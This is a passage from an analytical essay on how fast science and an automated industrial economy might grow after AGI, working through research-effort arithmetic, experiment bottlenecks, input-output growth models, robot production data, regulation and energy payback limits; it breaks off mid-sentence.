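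The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2040: Plan A* mainly as a recommendation, and predicts only the effects of the deal it proposes between the US and China. In the scenario, the two countries reach the deal in 2029, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies have to publish all their AI research, so dozens around the world catch up with the leaders. The two countries also deliberately enter what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", a play on the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack.

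Even with this delay, world GDP rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, which means growth of about 70% a year, or a doubling every 16 months. The wealth of the average person rises about as much, because population hardly changes and everyone receives a "Citizen's Dividend". According to the project, growth would be even faster if the governments hadn't agreed to severely limit AI progress and robot production.

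So the authors expect an economy under deliberate restraint to double almost as quickly as the robot zones in *AI 2027*. Surveyed economists expected the US economy to grow 3.5% a year in 2050, even with very capable AI, a rate that would raise output by only about 40% in a decade.

The story can't be graded yet because its deal isn't due until 2029. If no such deal happens, the figure of 200 can never be tested fairly, because it applies only to a world that follows the plan.

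The scenario also has a supplement on governing space, the *Space Governance Plan*, which the project lists under "Speculative Analysis", separately from its economic supplements. A treaty about AI would need such a plan because an early lead in self-expanding industry compounds in space just as it does on Earth, and a limit on robots that covered only Earth wouldn't prevent that.

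## Whether AGI would compress a century of science into a decade

Most forecasts of planet-scale industry before 2050 assume that AGI will make research much faster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for that assumption step by step and conclude that a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not, unless the world agrees to slow AI down. Their argument is strongest on how much research thinking AI could supply and weakest on laboratory work.

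### The growth of AI research effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse start with "AI research effort", which they measure by the number of remote human researchers who could make the same contribution. On the trends of early 2025, it would grow at least 25-fold a year, because computing power for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year and each unit of it does roughly ten times as much work of a given quality as it did a year before. As evidence for the tenfold figure, they cite the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT. That price fell from $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in late 2022 to about $0.04 less than three years later.

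Human research effort grows about 4% a year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster. That figure comes from dividing AI's annual growth rate of 2,400% by 4%, which exaggerates the gap. AI research effort doubles about every two and a half months and human effort about every 18 years, so a fairer ratio is about 80.

The next premise is that AI will reach parity, the point at which AI systems together do as much research thinking as all human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this within two decades, perhaps one. In their example, there are initially 100,000 expert-level AI researchers and about ten million human researchers. At 25-fold growth a year, the AIs would catch up in about 17 months. The date of parity therefore depends mostly on when the first expert-level AI researchers arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that high scores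 on science tests don't show that a model can do a researcher's job, which involves choosing a direction, working with other teams and waiting days for results.

They also need growth to continue after parity. In their conservative scenario, training runs have already reached the limits of available electricity, and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. In the aggressive scenario it grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred-trillion-fold. (Later in the essay they put the conservative figure at ten-billion-fold, but their own table supports only ten million.)

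Finally, they estimate how much technological progress a given rise in research effort would produce. They allow for two kinds of diminishing returns. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. With both effects included, they calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would take a 600-fold rise in research effort, or roughly one doubling a year.

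### Why ten times the pace takes hundreds of times the effort

Economists describe this relationship with an idea production function. A simple version is

g = θ × R^λ / A^β

Here g is the yearly growth rate of technology, R is research effort, A is the level of technology, and θ is a constant. A larger β means ideas get harder to find more quickly. The exponent λ measures crowding. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress when λ = 1 and less than doubles it when λ is lower.

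The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from the economist Nick Bloom and colleagues. Keeping Moore's law going takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while the progress that each unit of effort produces has fallen 41-fold. Progress by this measure has slowed to a little over half its 1930s pace. *The Eternal Complement*, an October 2026 essay by two OpenAI employees, Hemanth Asirvatham and Elliott Mokski, cites this evidence. The essay appeared on OpenAI's *Intelligence Age* site, and 华尔街见闻 published it in Chinese as *OpenAI员工长文：AI 时代的文明岔路*.

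Suppose research effort has to grow 4% a year to keep technology advancing steadily. After a century, the same step forward would take about 50 times as much effort as it does today, since 1.04^100 is about 50. Compressing that century of progress into a decade would take ten times today's effort at the start, if crowding has no effect. By the end of the decade it would take 10 × 50 = 500 times today's effort, because researchers would have used up a century's worth of easier ideas. With crowding, the final figure becomes 10^(1/λ) × 50.

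| λ | Effect of doubling research effort on the pace | Effort for a tenfold pace, at the start | Effort after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times today's | 500 times today's |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 22 times | 1,100 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 100 times | 5,000 times |

The 600-fold figure is in the same range. The 41-fold fall in productivity suggests that steady progress may require effort to grow by closer to 5% than 4%, which would more than double the figures in the last column. Even then, the required increase would be tiny compared with ten-million-fold growth, so diminishing returns alone don't refute the argument.

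Diminishing returns do limit how far the compression goes. If crowding has no effect, the next century of ordinary progress would take about 1,250 years of research at today's level of effort. The century after that would take about 50 times as long, or 63,000 years, and the third more than three million. This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse find that a ten-million-fold rise in effort yields only "over three hundred years" of progress. The simple version above gives about 315 years.

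### Years of progress per calendar year

MacAskill and Moorhouse average progress over all fields. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes a measure better suited to forecasts about factories and spacecraft. Her baseline is the average rate of progress over roughly the past 20 years in physical fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She supposes that AI automates all the intellectual work in those fields in 2028, and asks how many years of progress at the baseline rate they would then make in each calendar year.

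A century of progress in a decade is an average of 10 on this scale. In Cotra's fast scenario, the number barely changes for some months while AI improves its own software, then rises sharply. A century's worth of technology in one month would be a rate of 1,200. In her slow scenario, the number rises over several years as machines take over physical work too, so people would see robots and factories changing before AI had fully automated science.

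If there is no takeoff, the number stays near 1. Cotra notes that some sceptics think even that might require AI. The idea production function makes this plausible, because if effort has to grow 4% a year and the human research workforce stops growing, the growth has to come from something else.

A country that reaches AGI six months before its rival would get five years ahead in technology at a rate of 10, and six centuries ahead at a rate of 1,200. By the arithmetic above, the faster rate, equal to three centuries of progress in three months, would require about 13 million times today's research effort. In the conservative scenario, AI research effort would take about ten years after parity to grow that much.

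Cotra's measure also exposes a gap in one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's replies. They argue that slow fields can't hold back the average, because mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and computational biology could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine and high-energy physics made none. That's a fair defence of the claim as they state it, but theorems alone won't put a factory on the Moon, and Cotra's measure doesn't count progress in mathematics.

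### How experiments limit the speed-up

Suppose a research project takes ten years, and the team spends three of them growing cells and waiting for results. If AI does the other seven years' work in an instant, the project still takes three years, so it goes 3.3 times as fast. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the work can't go any faster, and the rest goes s times as fast, then

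speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

As s grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/f.

| Speed-up of the thinking | Overall, if experiments are 10% of the time | Overall, if experiments are 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 3.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 3.3 times |
| No limit | 10 times | 3.3 times |

If experiments take up 10% of research time and AI can't shorten them, a century of science would take at least a decade, even if the thinking took no time. If experiments take up 30%, it would take at least 30 years. Once thinking takes little time compared with experiments, smarter or more numerous AIs would make almost no difference to the pace.

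These limits may be too high, because they assume that each step forward will need no more experiments than it does today. Experiments may also yield less as the easy results run out. If their yield falls at the same 4% a year and nobody builds more laboratories, a decade at ten times today's research effort would produce only about 41 years of progress, and a decade at 3.3 times would produce about 21.

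The actual share of experiments varies a lot by field. For Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), Hermle, Jones, Althoff and colleagues sorted about 207,000 research sessions by field and task. According to Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), gathering data takes up 28.6% of research time, excluding teaching, reviewing and similar work. That is close to the 30% example, but the two figures measure different things. Some data gathering happens online, where AI can speed it up. Amdahl's law also applies to the time a project takes, which a laboratory can shorten by hiring more people to work in parallel, even if the total hours of work stay the same.

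Hermle and colleagues also modelled how much research output AI could add, presenting their results as scenarios rather than forecasts. In statistics and computer science, output would roughly double with current AI and rise at most 15- or 16-fold if AI automated every step that isn't physical. If the simple formula applied, that ceiling would mean that about 6% of the work can't go faster. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

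Amdahl's law assumes that research needs thinking and experiments in fixed proportions, so extra thinking can never replace a missing experiment. Economists often use a more flexible formula, in which research output is proportional to T^0.7 × E^0.3, where T is thinking and E is experiments. A thousand times as much thinking with the same number of experiments would then raise output by a factor of 1,000^0.7, or about 126. So a 30% share for experiments could limit the speedup to 3.3 times or not limit it at all, depending on how well thinking can replace experiments.

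MacAskill and Moorhouse account for the need for experiments and equipment by raising the increase in effort they require tenfold, from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. That is reasonable if more thinking can always make up for missing experiments, as the flexible formula assumes. If it can't, ten times more thinking won't help. They give reasons to expect that thinking can replace much experimental work, but the factor of ten is a guess.

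### Mathematics, biology and materials in 2026

AI has advanced fastest where research needs no experiments. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Also in 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, faster than any drug or alloy could pass its tests.

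The choice of questions can also hold research back, as experiments can. The physicist Matthew Schwartz worked with Claude to build a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude then found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Claude-shaped science* that many of these connections were correct but scientifically unremarkable until experts steered the work towards questions that mattered in their fields. AGI should, by definition, be able to judge which questions matter, but in October 2026 people still had to do so.

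The broadest evidence is a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. If they can do 40 hours of work in 33, they can do about 21% more in a 40-hour week, far less than the tenfold increase needed to compress a century into a decade. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

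Checking AI's work also takes time. Codreanu told Peter Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of surveyed scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. These figures are uncertain because Codreanu and colleagues recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and because people are not very good at estimating how much time a tool saves them. Still, a growing pile of untested ideas is what one would expect from Amdahl's law when thinking speeds up but testing doesn't.

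Usage data show the same pattern. In the Anthropic study, writing made up 32% of Claude sessions, twice its share of research time, while data gathering made up only about 12%, less than half its share. Scientists hardly used Claude for the tasks that Hermle and colleagues rated least suitable for AI, which included most physical work. Their automatic classifier picked the right task in 69% of test cases, so the broad categories are more reliable than the details. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages about science. Among those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they had all signed up for an AI product, and the survey did not measure whether discovery had sped up.

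Protein research shows how much AI can do without experiments and where experiments are still needed. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that doing the same with laboratory methods would, in some ways, have taken millions of researcher-years. But Hall explains that biologists still have to make a protein and test it in a living system to learn what it does. Drug discovery hasn't sped up nearly as much as mathematics. Software for biologists' desk work also still needs supervision. Researchers who tried Claude Science, Anthropic's toolkit for scientists, told The Scientist that they had to check its work carefully because it occasionally made mistakes.

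Materials research probably falls in between, because robots can already do some of the testing. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has a robotic arm that works among trays of sample jars, and some automated laboratories run day and night. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that such laboratories can handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and can be prohibitively expensive. Experiments on animals are much harder to automate. This difference matters for the 2030s and 2040s because solar cells, batteries and robot parts depend much more on chemistry and materials than on animal tests.

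None of this directly tests the claim about AGI, because today's AI can't do all of a scientist's thinking, let alone run a laboratory. But the 2026 evidence shows which part of the work piles up first as thinking takes less time and effort.

### Can better thinking replace experiments?

The hardest experiments to speed up are those that have to happen one after another. Suppose a chemist has to make three choices, with ten options each, and has to find the right option for one before starting on the next. That takes at most 30 tests in three rounds. To finish in a single round, the laboratory would have to test all 1,000 combinations at once. With ten choices, there would be ten billion combinations.

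Better thinking helps a great deal here because, with enough good guesses, a laboratory can replace a long series of experiments with a few large batches. If an AI could rule out in advance eight of the ten options for each of ten choices, only 1,024 combinations would remain, and a well-equipped laboratory might test them all in one round. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue more generally that, if experiments are scarce, it's worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the best ones and analysing the results.

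But some experiments take a fixed time however well they are designed. A trial that has to show whether a drug is still safe after five years takes five years, so a decade has room for only two such trials in a row. Regulators add to the delay in medicine. AI could help by preparing applications or by giving officials enough confidence to approve treatments sooner, but faster paperwork would not make side effects appear earlier. A solar cell or a robot arm usually needs no trial on people, so medical regulation is a weaker objection to forecasts about industry than to forecasts about curing diseases. Rules about where people may build are a separate obstacle and affect factories more than research.

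Asirvatham and Mokski make the objection more general. Ideas and the means of carrying them out are what economists call complementary inputs, so more of one makes the other more valuable. Galileo needed two lenses and a tube to see further than anyone before him. The James Webb Space Telescope cost $10 billion and involved more than 300 organisations from 14 countries. A chip factory costs five times as much as it did 30 years ago. If this continues, they suggest, a superintelligence might design the next hundred years of experiments in an afternoon and then wait a hundred years for the results. They call this a civilisation of "width" because it can advance only by building more laboratories, machines and organisations.

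They also describe the opposite possibility, a civilisation of "depth", in which better reasoning yields more knowledge from each experiment. Scientists have collected far more data than they have understood, so a better mind might find new laws in old measurements. Simulations could settle most of the remaining questions, leaving a few that need experiments. Einstein worked out relativity from very little data, and Mendeleev used gaps in the periodic table to predict undiscovered elements. Asirvatham and Mokski don't say which kind of civilisation is more likely, and they expect a mixture of the two.

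The Higgs boson, one of their examples of depth, also shows the limits of depth. Physicists proposed the particle in 1964 and had good theoretical reason to expect it, but they didn't detect it until 2012, after building a collider 27 kilometres around. They knew roughly what to look for from theory and avoided many pointless experiments, but the date of the discovery depended on the machine. Engineers are often in the same position, because customers won't buy a battery on the strength of a theory alone.

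Simulation is probably the best answer to the shortage of experiments in physical technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse list materials science, robotics and biochemistry among the fields where good simulations could often replace experiments. Simulation works best where researchers already have reliable equations, as they do for much of spaceflight, because computers can then rule out most bad designs before anyone builds one. In more complicated cases, AI has to learn how the system behaves from measurements, which come from the same scarce experiments. Hall reports that data for simulating larger and more complex experiments are scarce. A laboratory could reduce the shortage by running experiments chosen mainly to improve the simulator, but this would delay the benefits.

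In the earlier calculation, cutting experiment time by two-thirds was enough to raise the limit from 3.3 to 10. Such a cut seems achievable in some areas of materials science and robotics, where tests are short and robots can run many at once. It seems much less likely for technologies that need large, unique machines or years of observation.

The remaining option is to build many more laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to run more experiments under AI direction at first, and robots to take over later. More laboratories would help with everything except waiting time, but the economy would have to produce the extra instruments, buildings and robots. The pace of physical research after AGI therefore depends partly on how fast an automated economy can expand with the technology it already has.

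## How fast an automated economy could grow

Rich countries put little of their output into expansion because new factories need workers. According to Binder, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the remaining fifth replaces worn-out equipment. Once factories can make robot workers, it becomes worthwhile to put far more of each year's output into expansion. Growth then depends on how quickly machines, mines and power plants can produce more of themselves.

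### A toy economy with two sectors

Imagine an economy with 1,000 machines and 1,000 people, one to run each machine. A machine in the materials sector produces 10 tonnes of materials a year. A machine in the machine-building sector makes two new machines a year, using 5 tonnes of materials for each. Machines can't switch sectors, and a tenth of them wear out every year.

An economy with only 1,000 people has no reason to own more than 1,000 machines, so it doesn't grow. Each year, 50 machines build the 100 replacements, and the other 950 produce 9,500 tonnes of materials. Machine-building takes 500 tonnes, and the rest goes into houses, furniture and other consumer goods.

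If the machines can run themselves, the economy grows fastest with half of them in each sector, because any other mix would leave either machines or materials unused. Then 500 machines produce 5,000 tonnes of material, and the other 500 turn it into 1,000 new machines. After 100 old machines wear out, 1,900 remain, a rise of 90%.

But the economy starts with only 50 machine-builders. If it sends each new machine to the sector that needs it most, this happens:

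| Start of year | Making materials | Building machines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 855 | 145 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 770 | 420 | 1,190 |
| 4 | 956 | 956 | 1,912 |
| 5 | 1,816 | 1,817 | 3,633 |

The total doesn't rise in the first year, because the 50 machine-builders can only replace what wears out. The first doubling takes just over three years, and the next takes about one. By the fourth year, this growth leaves no materials for consumers' houses or furniture.

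The growth rate also follows from an equation. To build k machines a year, the economy needs k/2 machines in machine-building and another k/2 to supply the materials, or k in total. The new machines have to cover growth at rate g and wear at rate 0.1, so k = (g + 0.1) × k, which gives g = 0.9. In the table, new machines start work at the beginning of the next year. If each started as soon as it was finished, the total would double in 0.69/0.9 years, or about nine months, instead of 13.

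### Binder's calculation for the United States

Binder does this for 402 American industries, using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the US would need in 1950. His projection was within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure. The US government surveys businesses every five years to compile such tables, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns. The latest set covers 2017.

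With many industries, the balance becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of every industry. For each unit of yearly output, A gives the inputs industries use up, D the equipment they must replace, and K the equipment they need. John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest growth rate g that such an economy can sustain, and the mix of industries that sustains it.

The technical series behind the essay, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, models an economy in which robots and data centers replace human workers. In this model, a $30,000 robot working around the clock does the work of about four full-time employees, and a $425,000 server, including its building and cooling, does the mental work of about 130. The table shows how long output takes to double, with each row adding an assumption to those above it.

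| Assumption | Plants used as today | Plants staffed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy cost more | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Buildings take six months to come into use, equipment one | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume almost half of output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The essay's headline estimate, a doubling roughly every year, comes from the upper part of this table. Its 20-month doubling time for an economy that reinvests half its output is shorter than the 2.2 years in the last row, probably because the essay's figure leaves out construction lags.

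In Binder's own series, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 when plants run as they do today, though he writes that even a rise that large wouldn't affect growth significantly. Computing is the bigger risk, because the figure of 130 people per server depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. In a reply to readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he accepts that growth could slow a lot if computing cost 1,000 times more, but he expects the cost to fall quickly.

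Other assumptions make the estimate too slow. American factories in 2017 had offices, canteens and vehicle cabs that robots don't need. Their owners also bought machines that last 30 years, which makes little sense when the economy doubles every year. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* redesigns production around cheap robots and gets doubling times of four to eight months. It also finds that the maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947, because companies kept replacing workers with expensive machinery. If robot labor is cheap, a 1947 steel mill with many workers and little equipment may be the better model.

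These figures describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of American output today to about 17% at maximum growth, and construction from under 5% to almost 20%. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore calculates the fastest route from today's mix that doesn't let consumption fall. On that route, the output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Electricity grows slowest because it is already a large industry and power plants need a lot of capital. If the economy invests half its output and new capital takes half a year to come into use, electricity output doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. Scrapping shops and offices for parts saves a few months at most.

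In the early years of an automated economy, Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machine tools and builders. The prices of physical goods would therefore rise at first, and more people might work in factories than before.

### Forethought's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) expects physical output to grow in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, who could wear cameras and microphones while an AI tells them how to do each step better. The research group guesses this could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from better workers, threefold from better-run firms, and twofold from office workers who move into manual jobs. That looks too high without a lot of new equipment, because a steel mill that already runs day and night won't produce ten times as much steel no matter how good its workers are.

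Fully automated robot factories come next. Together, the factories would make every part of every machine in them, though no single robot would copy itself. Forethought expects growth to speed up as production gets cheaper with experience, with the number of robots doubling one to five times before the growth rate doubles. Nanotechnology comes last, with machines that might double in number in days or weeks, as fruit flies and rats do.

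Forethought estimates the initial doubling time of the robot factories in two ways, and both give about a year. One compares the yearly output of American factories with the value of their equipment and buildings. Manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would take about two years to produce as much capital as it has. Forethought then shortens this to a year or less, mainly because AI managers might make factories two to four times as productive. Forethought prints the dollar figures in billions, which must be a slip, because *The AI Industrial Explosion* counts about $27 trillion of private plant and equipment in the US.

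The other estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual laborer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and worked better than the average laborer, would do about $240,000 of work a year. It would cost about $100,000, so it would pay for itself in five months. If new factories have to be built, the payback time rises to between one and two years. Doing without human engineers and managers lowers it again to about one year.

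The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it appears, because Forethought thanks him and a colleague for suggesting the factory comparison. Forethought puts less weight on the humanoid comparison. It also describes its piece as a rough research note, and at one point puts the initial doubling time at "a few years". Growth theory offers more independent support. Economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone, so that machines can replicate themselves, would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not.

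### How fast robot production grows today

Robot production has been growing much more slowly than in either calculation. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimate that production has doubled about every three years on average, with large differences between types of robot.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
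| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The rate for humanoids is unlikely to last, because they started from almost nothing and most buyers want them for research or marketing. The average is also a poor guide to an automated economy, because people still build the robots, and demand limits production since today's robots can do only a few jobs.

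The parts needed for a faster expansion matter more. A humanoid has 20 to 40 precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into force at a joint. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, manufacturers could build about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times as many as in 2025. Denain and Rivière think makers could produce 10 to 30 times as many reducers if demand suddenly soared, since reducers, unlike chips, don't have to be made in clean rooms.

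Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. For comparison, American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year after it. Binder's model passes 20 million robots around its fourth year, near the optimistic end of this range. *AI 2027* goes beyond the range, with a million robots a month by the end of 2028, but not all of them need be humanoids and superintelligent AI plans their production. Denain and Rivière assume human managers and leave out robots that build robots, so their figures describe only the first few years.

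### Where growth could get stuck

**Tasks that resist automation.** The economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which every task is essential, so total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in infinite amounts. Binder answers that people freed from other work could do the tasks machines can't. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. Amdahl's law gives the same ceiling for research when 5% of the work can't go faster. Twenty-fold growth takes a little over four doublings, so the economy could reach this limit within a decade of full automation. Binder expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then, which is reasonable for fitting cables but less so for jobs legally reserved for people.

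**Factory lead times.** Machines can't multiply faster than builders can install them. If capital would grow at rate r without delays, and each new unit takes L years to come into use, the actual rate g satisfies

g = r × e^(−gL)

With r = 0.8, output doubles in 10 months without a delay, 14 months with a half-year delay, and 22 months with a two-year delay. Better machines also help less when delays are long. Doubling r would halve the doubling time if there were no delay, but with a two-year delay the doubling time only falls from 22 months to 15.

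Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, while Denain and Rivière find that comparable projects in most Western countries take two years or more. Refitting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. The average delay between installing materials and starting production is only about half the construction time, because builders install some of the materials near the end.

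Customers wait years for transformers and gas turbines. *The AI Industrial Explosion* leaves out these waits because they come from order backlogs, not from the time it takes to build the equipment. That is reasonable for an economy that already has enough transformer factories, but at the start of a boom everyone would join the same queue. Advanced chips could cause a similar delay. When readers raised this, Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital such an economy needs, but said he hadn't investigated the problem in detail.

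**Supply chains and friction.** In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist and science fiction writer Kaveh (2026) says AI forecasters treat the physical world like a chessboard, on which the smarter player always finds a way to win. Kaveh argues that real materials have to cross oceans, and that no amount of intelligence can duplicate global supply chains overnight. The criticism is aimed at *AI 2027*, in which AI has to build a machine civilisation by 2030 before it kills nearly everyone. It applies less to Binder's calculation, which needs no secrecy and allows years for the first doubling. Binder also includes freight in his tables as an industry like any other.

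Even so, an industry in Binder's tables can contain thousands of different products. A shortage of planetary gearboxes could stop robot production while the tables showed plenty of machinery. The transition model also has a planner who knows years in advance what every industry will need. Real companies would order too much of one part and too little of another, and some would go bankrupt. Binder's four years for the first doubling of electricity therefore looks more like a good outcome than a typical one, though these problems don't put a fixed limit on growth.

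**Weak demand.** Another reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would be "buying a car every other day". One answer is that people could want much more than they have. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take over ten times today's physical output. So demand could last through the first three doublings, an eightfold increase, if people who lose their wages get income from somewhere else. After that, growth depends more on buyers whose wants have no obvious limit, such as armies or AI companies. In the model, factories can exist solely to build more factories, but an owner still has to prefer that to spending the money.

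Reposting Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Grilo commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. This is correct, because a maximum growth rate is not a forecast. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that economists who expect slow growth are really predicting that full automation won't happen. But the economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected only 3.5% growth even when they assumed that robots could do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. They must doubt whether companies would use the robots, investors would pay for them and governments would allow them, none of which input-output tables measure.

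### Would societies allow it?

Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion, but he thinks competition would defeat an outright ban because "someone would say yes." If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move next door. If the US gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. If both gave them up, they would have to keep every other country from using them, even as the possible profits grew. The explosion might not need a large investor to start it. In a simplified model in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, putting 0.1% of American GDP, about $30 billion a year, into self-expanding factories doubles the economy in about twelve years.

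Some history supports him. Japan's rulers restricted foreign trade and technology for over two centuries, until American warships forced them to open ports in the 1850s. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to produce them. Military power was at stake in both cases, as it would be with automated factories that can make drones and shells.

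But countries have also turned down profitable technologies for decades. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, although reactors had once supplied almost a third of its electricity and neighbouring France kept its own running. Farmers in the European Union grow hardly any genetically modified crops, while farmers in the US and Brazil plant them on most of their soybean fields. These examples show that voters can hold out against competition when the cost is modest. Refusing robots would cost far more, and the whole world would be harder to hold back than a few countries. If two economies started out the same size and one doubled its output every year while the other didn't grow, the first would be about 1,000 times larger after a decade.

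Worldwide restraint has worked better when outsiders could detect violations. The 1987 Montreal Protocol ended most production of the gases that damage the ozone layer, partly because companies had affordable substitutes. When emissions of one banned gas rose again in eastern China, scientists detected the increase through air measurements, and emissions then fell. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963. One reason is that making the fuel requires specialised plants that inspectors and intelligence agencies can look for.

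If the US and China both wanted to limit automated industry, governments would have a realistic chance of enforcing the limit in the early years. Satellites could spot a country that doubled its factories and power plants every year, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Unlike ozone-depleting gases, however, the robots have no substitute that would give countries the same wealth and military strength. The limit would also have to be strict to prevent rapid growth, since even the restraint agreed in *AI 2040* leaves world output growing by about 70% a year.

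Governments could slow growth a great deal without banning anything, depending on how they write the rules. If a permit takes two extra years but anyone can get one, companies can apply early and growth remains exponential. But growth becomes linear if a government approves only a fixed number of new power plants each year. A country that let its electricity supply rise each year by 5% of today's level would take 20 years to double it, however many robots it had. Many places already ration building land and grid connections in roughly this way, so existing rules could hold back an industrial explosion locally.

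Such rules might be hard to keep in place. Binder points out that governments have always needed their people as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some leverage. A government that lived off automated factories would need its citizens less, much as rulers with oil wells can ignore their populations. Voters who want limits therefore have the most power before automation has gone far. The slow first doubling would help them by leaving a few years when the boom is already visible but most of the economy still depends on human workers.

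## Energy, materials and heat limits on planet-scale industry

An automated economy can't grow faster than its power supply, and building more power plants takes energy. The energy payback time of a solar panel, or of a whole power system, is how long it takes to produce the energy used to build it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. A field of 1,000 such panels produces enough energy each day to build 100 more. Even if labor, land and machinery were free and all the power went into new panels, the field couldn't grow by more than 10% a day, so it would take at least a week to double.

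For an energy payback time T, the growth rate can't exceed 1/T, so the doubling time can't be shorter than about 0.69 × T. If half the energy goes to homes, hospitals and other industries, the shortest possible doubling time is twice as long.

Binder applied this to an American economy that runs entirely on electricity from today's solar panels. The power sector then has a payback time of about 1.6 years, far longer than that of any other sector he lists, and can't double in less than about 13 months. He therefore expects an economy that gives up fossil fuels at today's costs to double in closer to two years than one.

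### A power system built to last a year

Most of the material in today's solar panels helps them survive 25 years outdoors. Panels don't need to last that long in an economy that doubles every few months, so Binder designed a solar power system to last one year, with every part as light as possible.

The panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Robots unroll it over the ground like farm sheeting and pin it down with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Batteries made mostly of iron ore store power for the night, and overhead lines carry it 1,000 kilometres. The whole system takes about 10 days to generate as much energy as was used to build it. Nearly two thirds of that energy goes into converters, cables and towers, and only about a sixth into the panels.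 If the power were used on site and only in daylight, the equipment needed would generate the energy used to build it in under two days.

The factories take energy to build too, and this matters more when growth is fast, because most factories are then new and have produced little. For the 1,000-kilometre design with storage, Binder's estimates give

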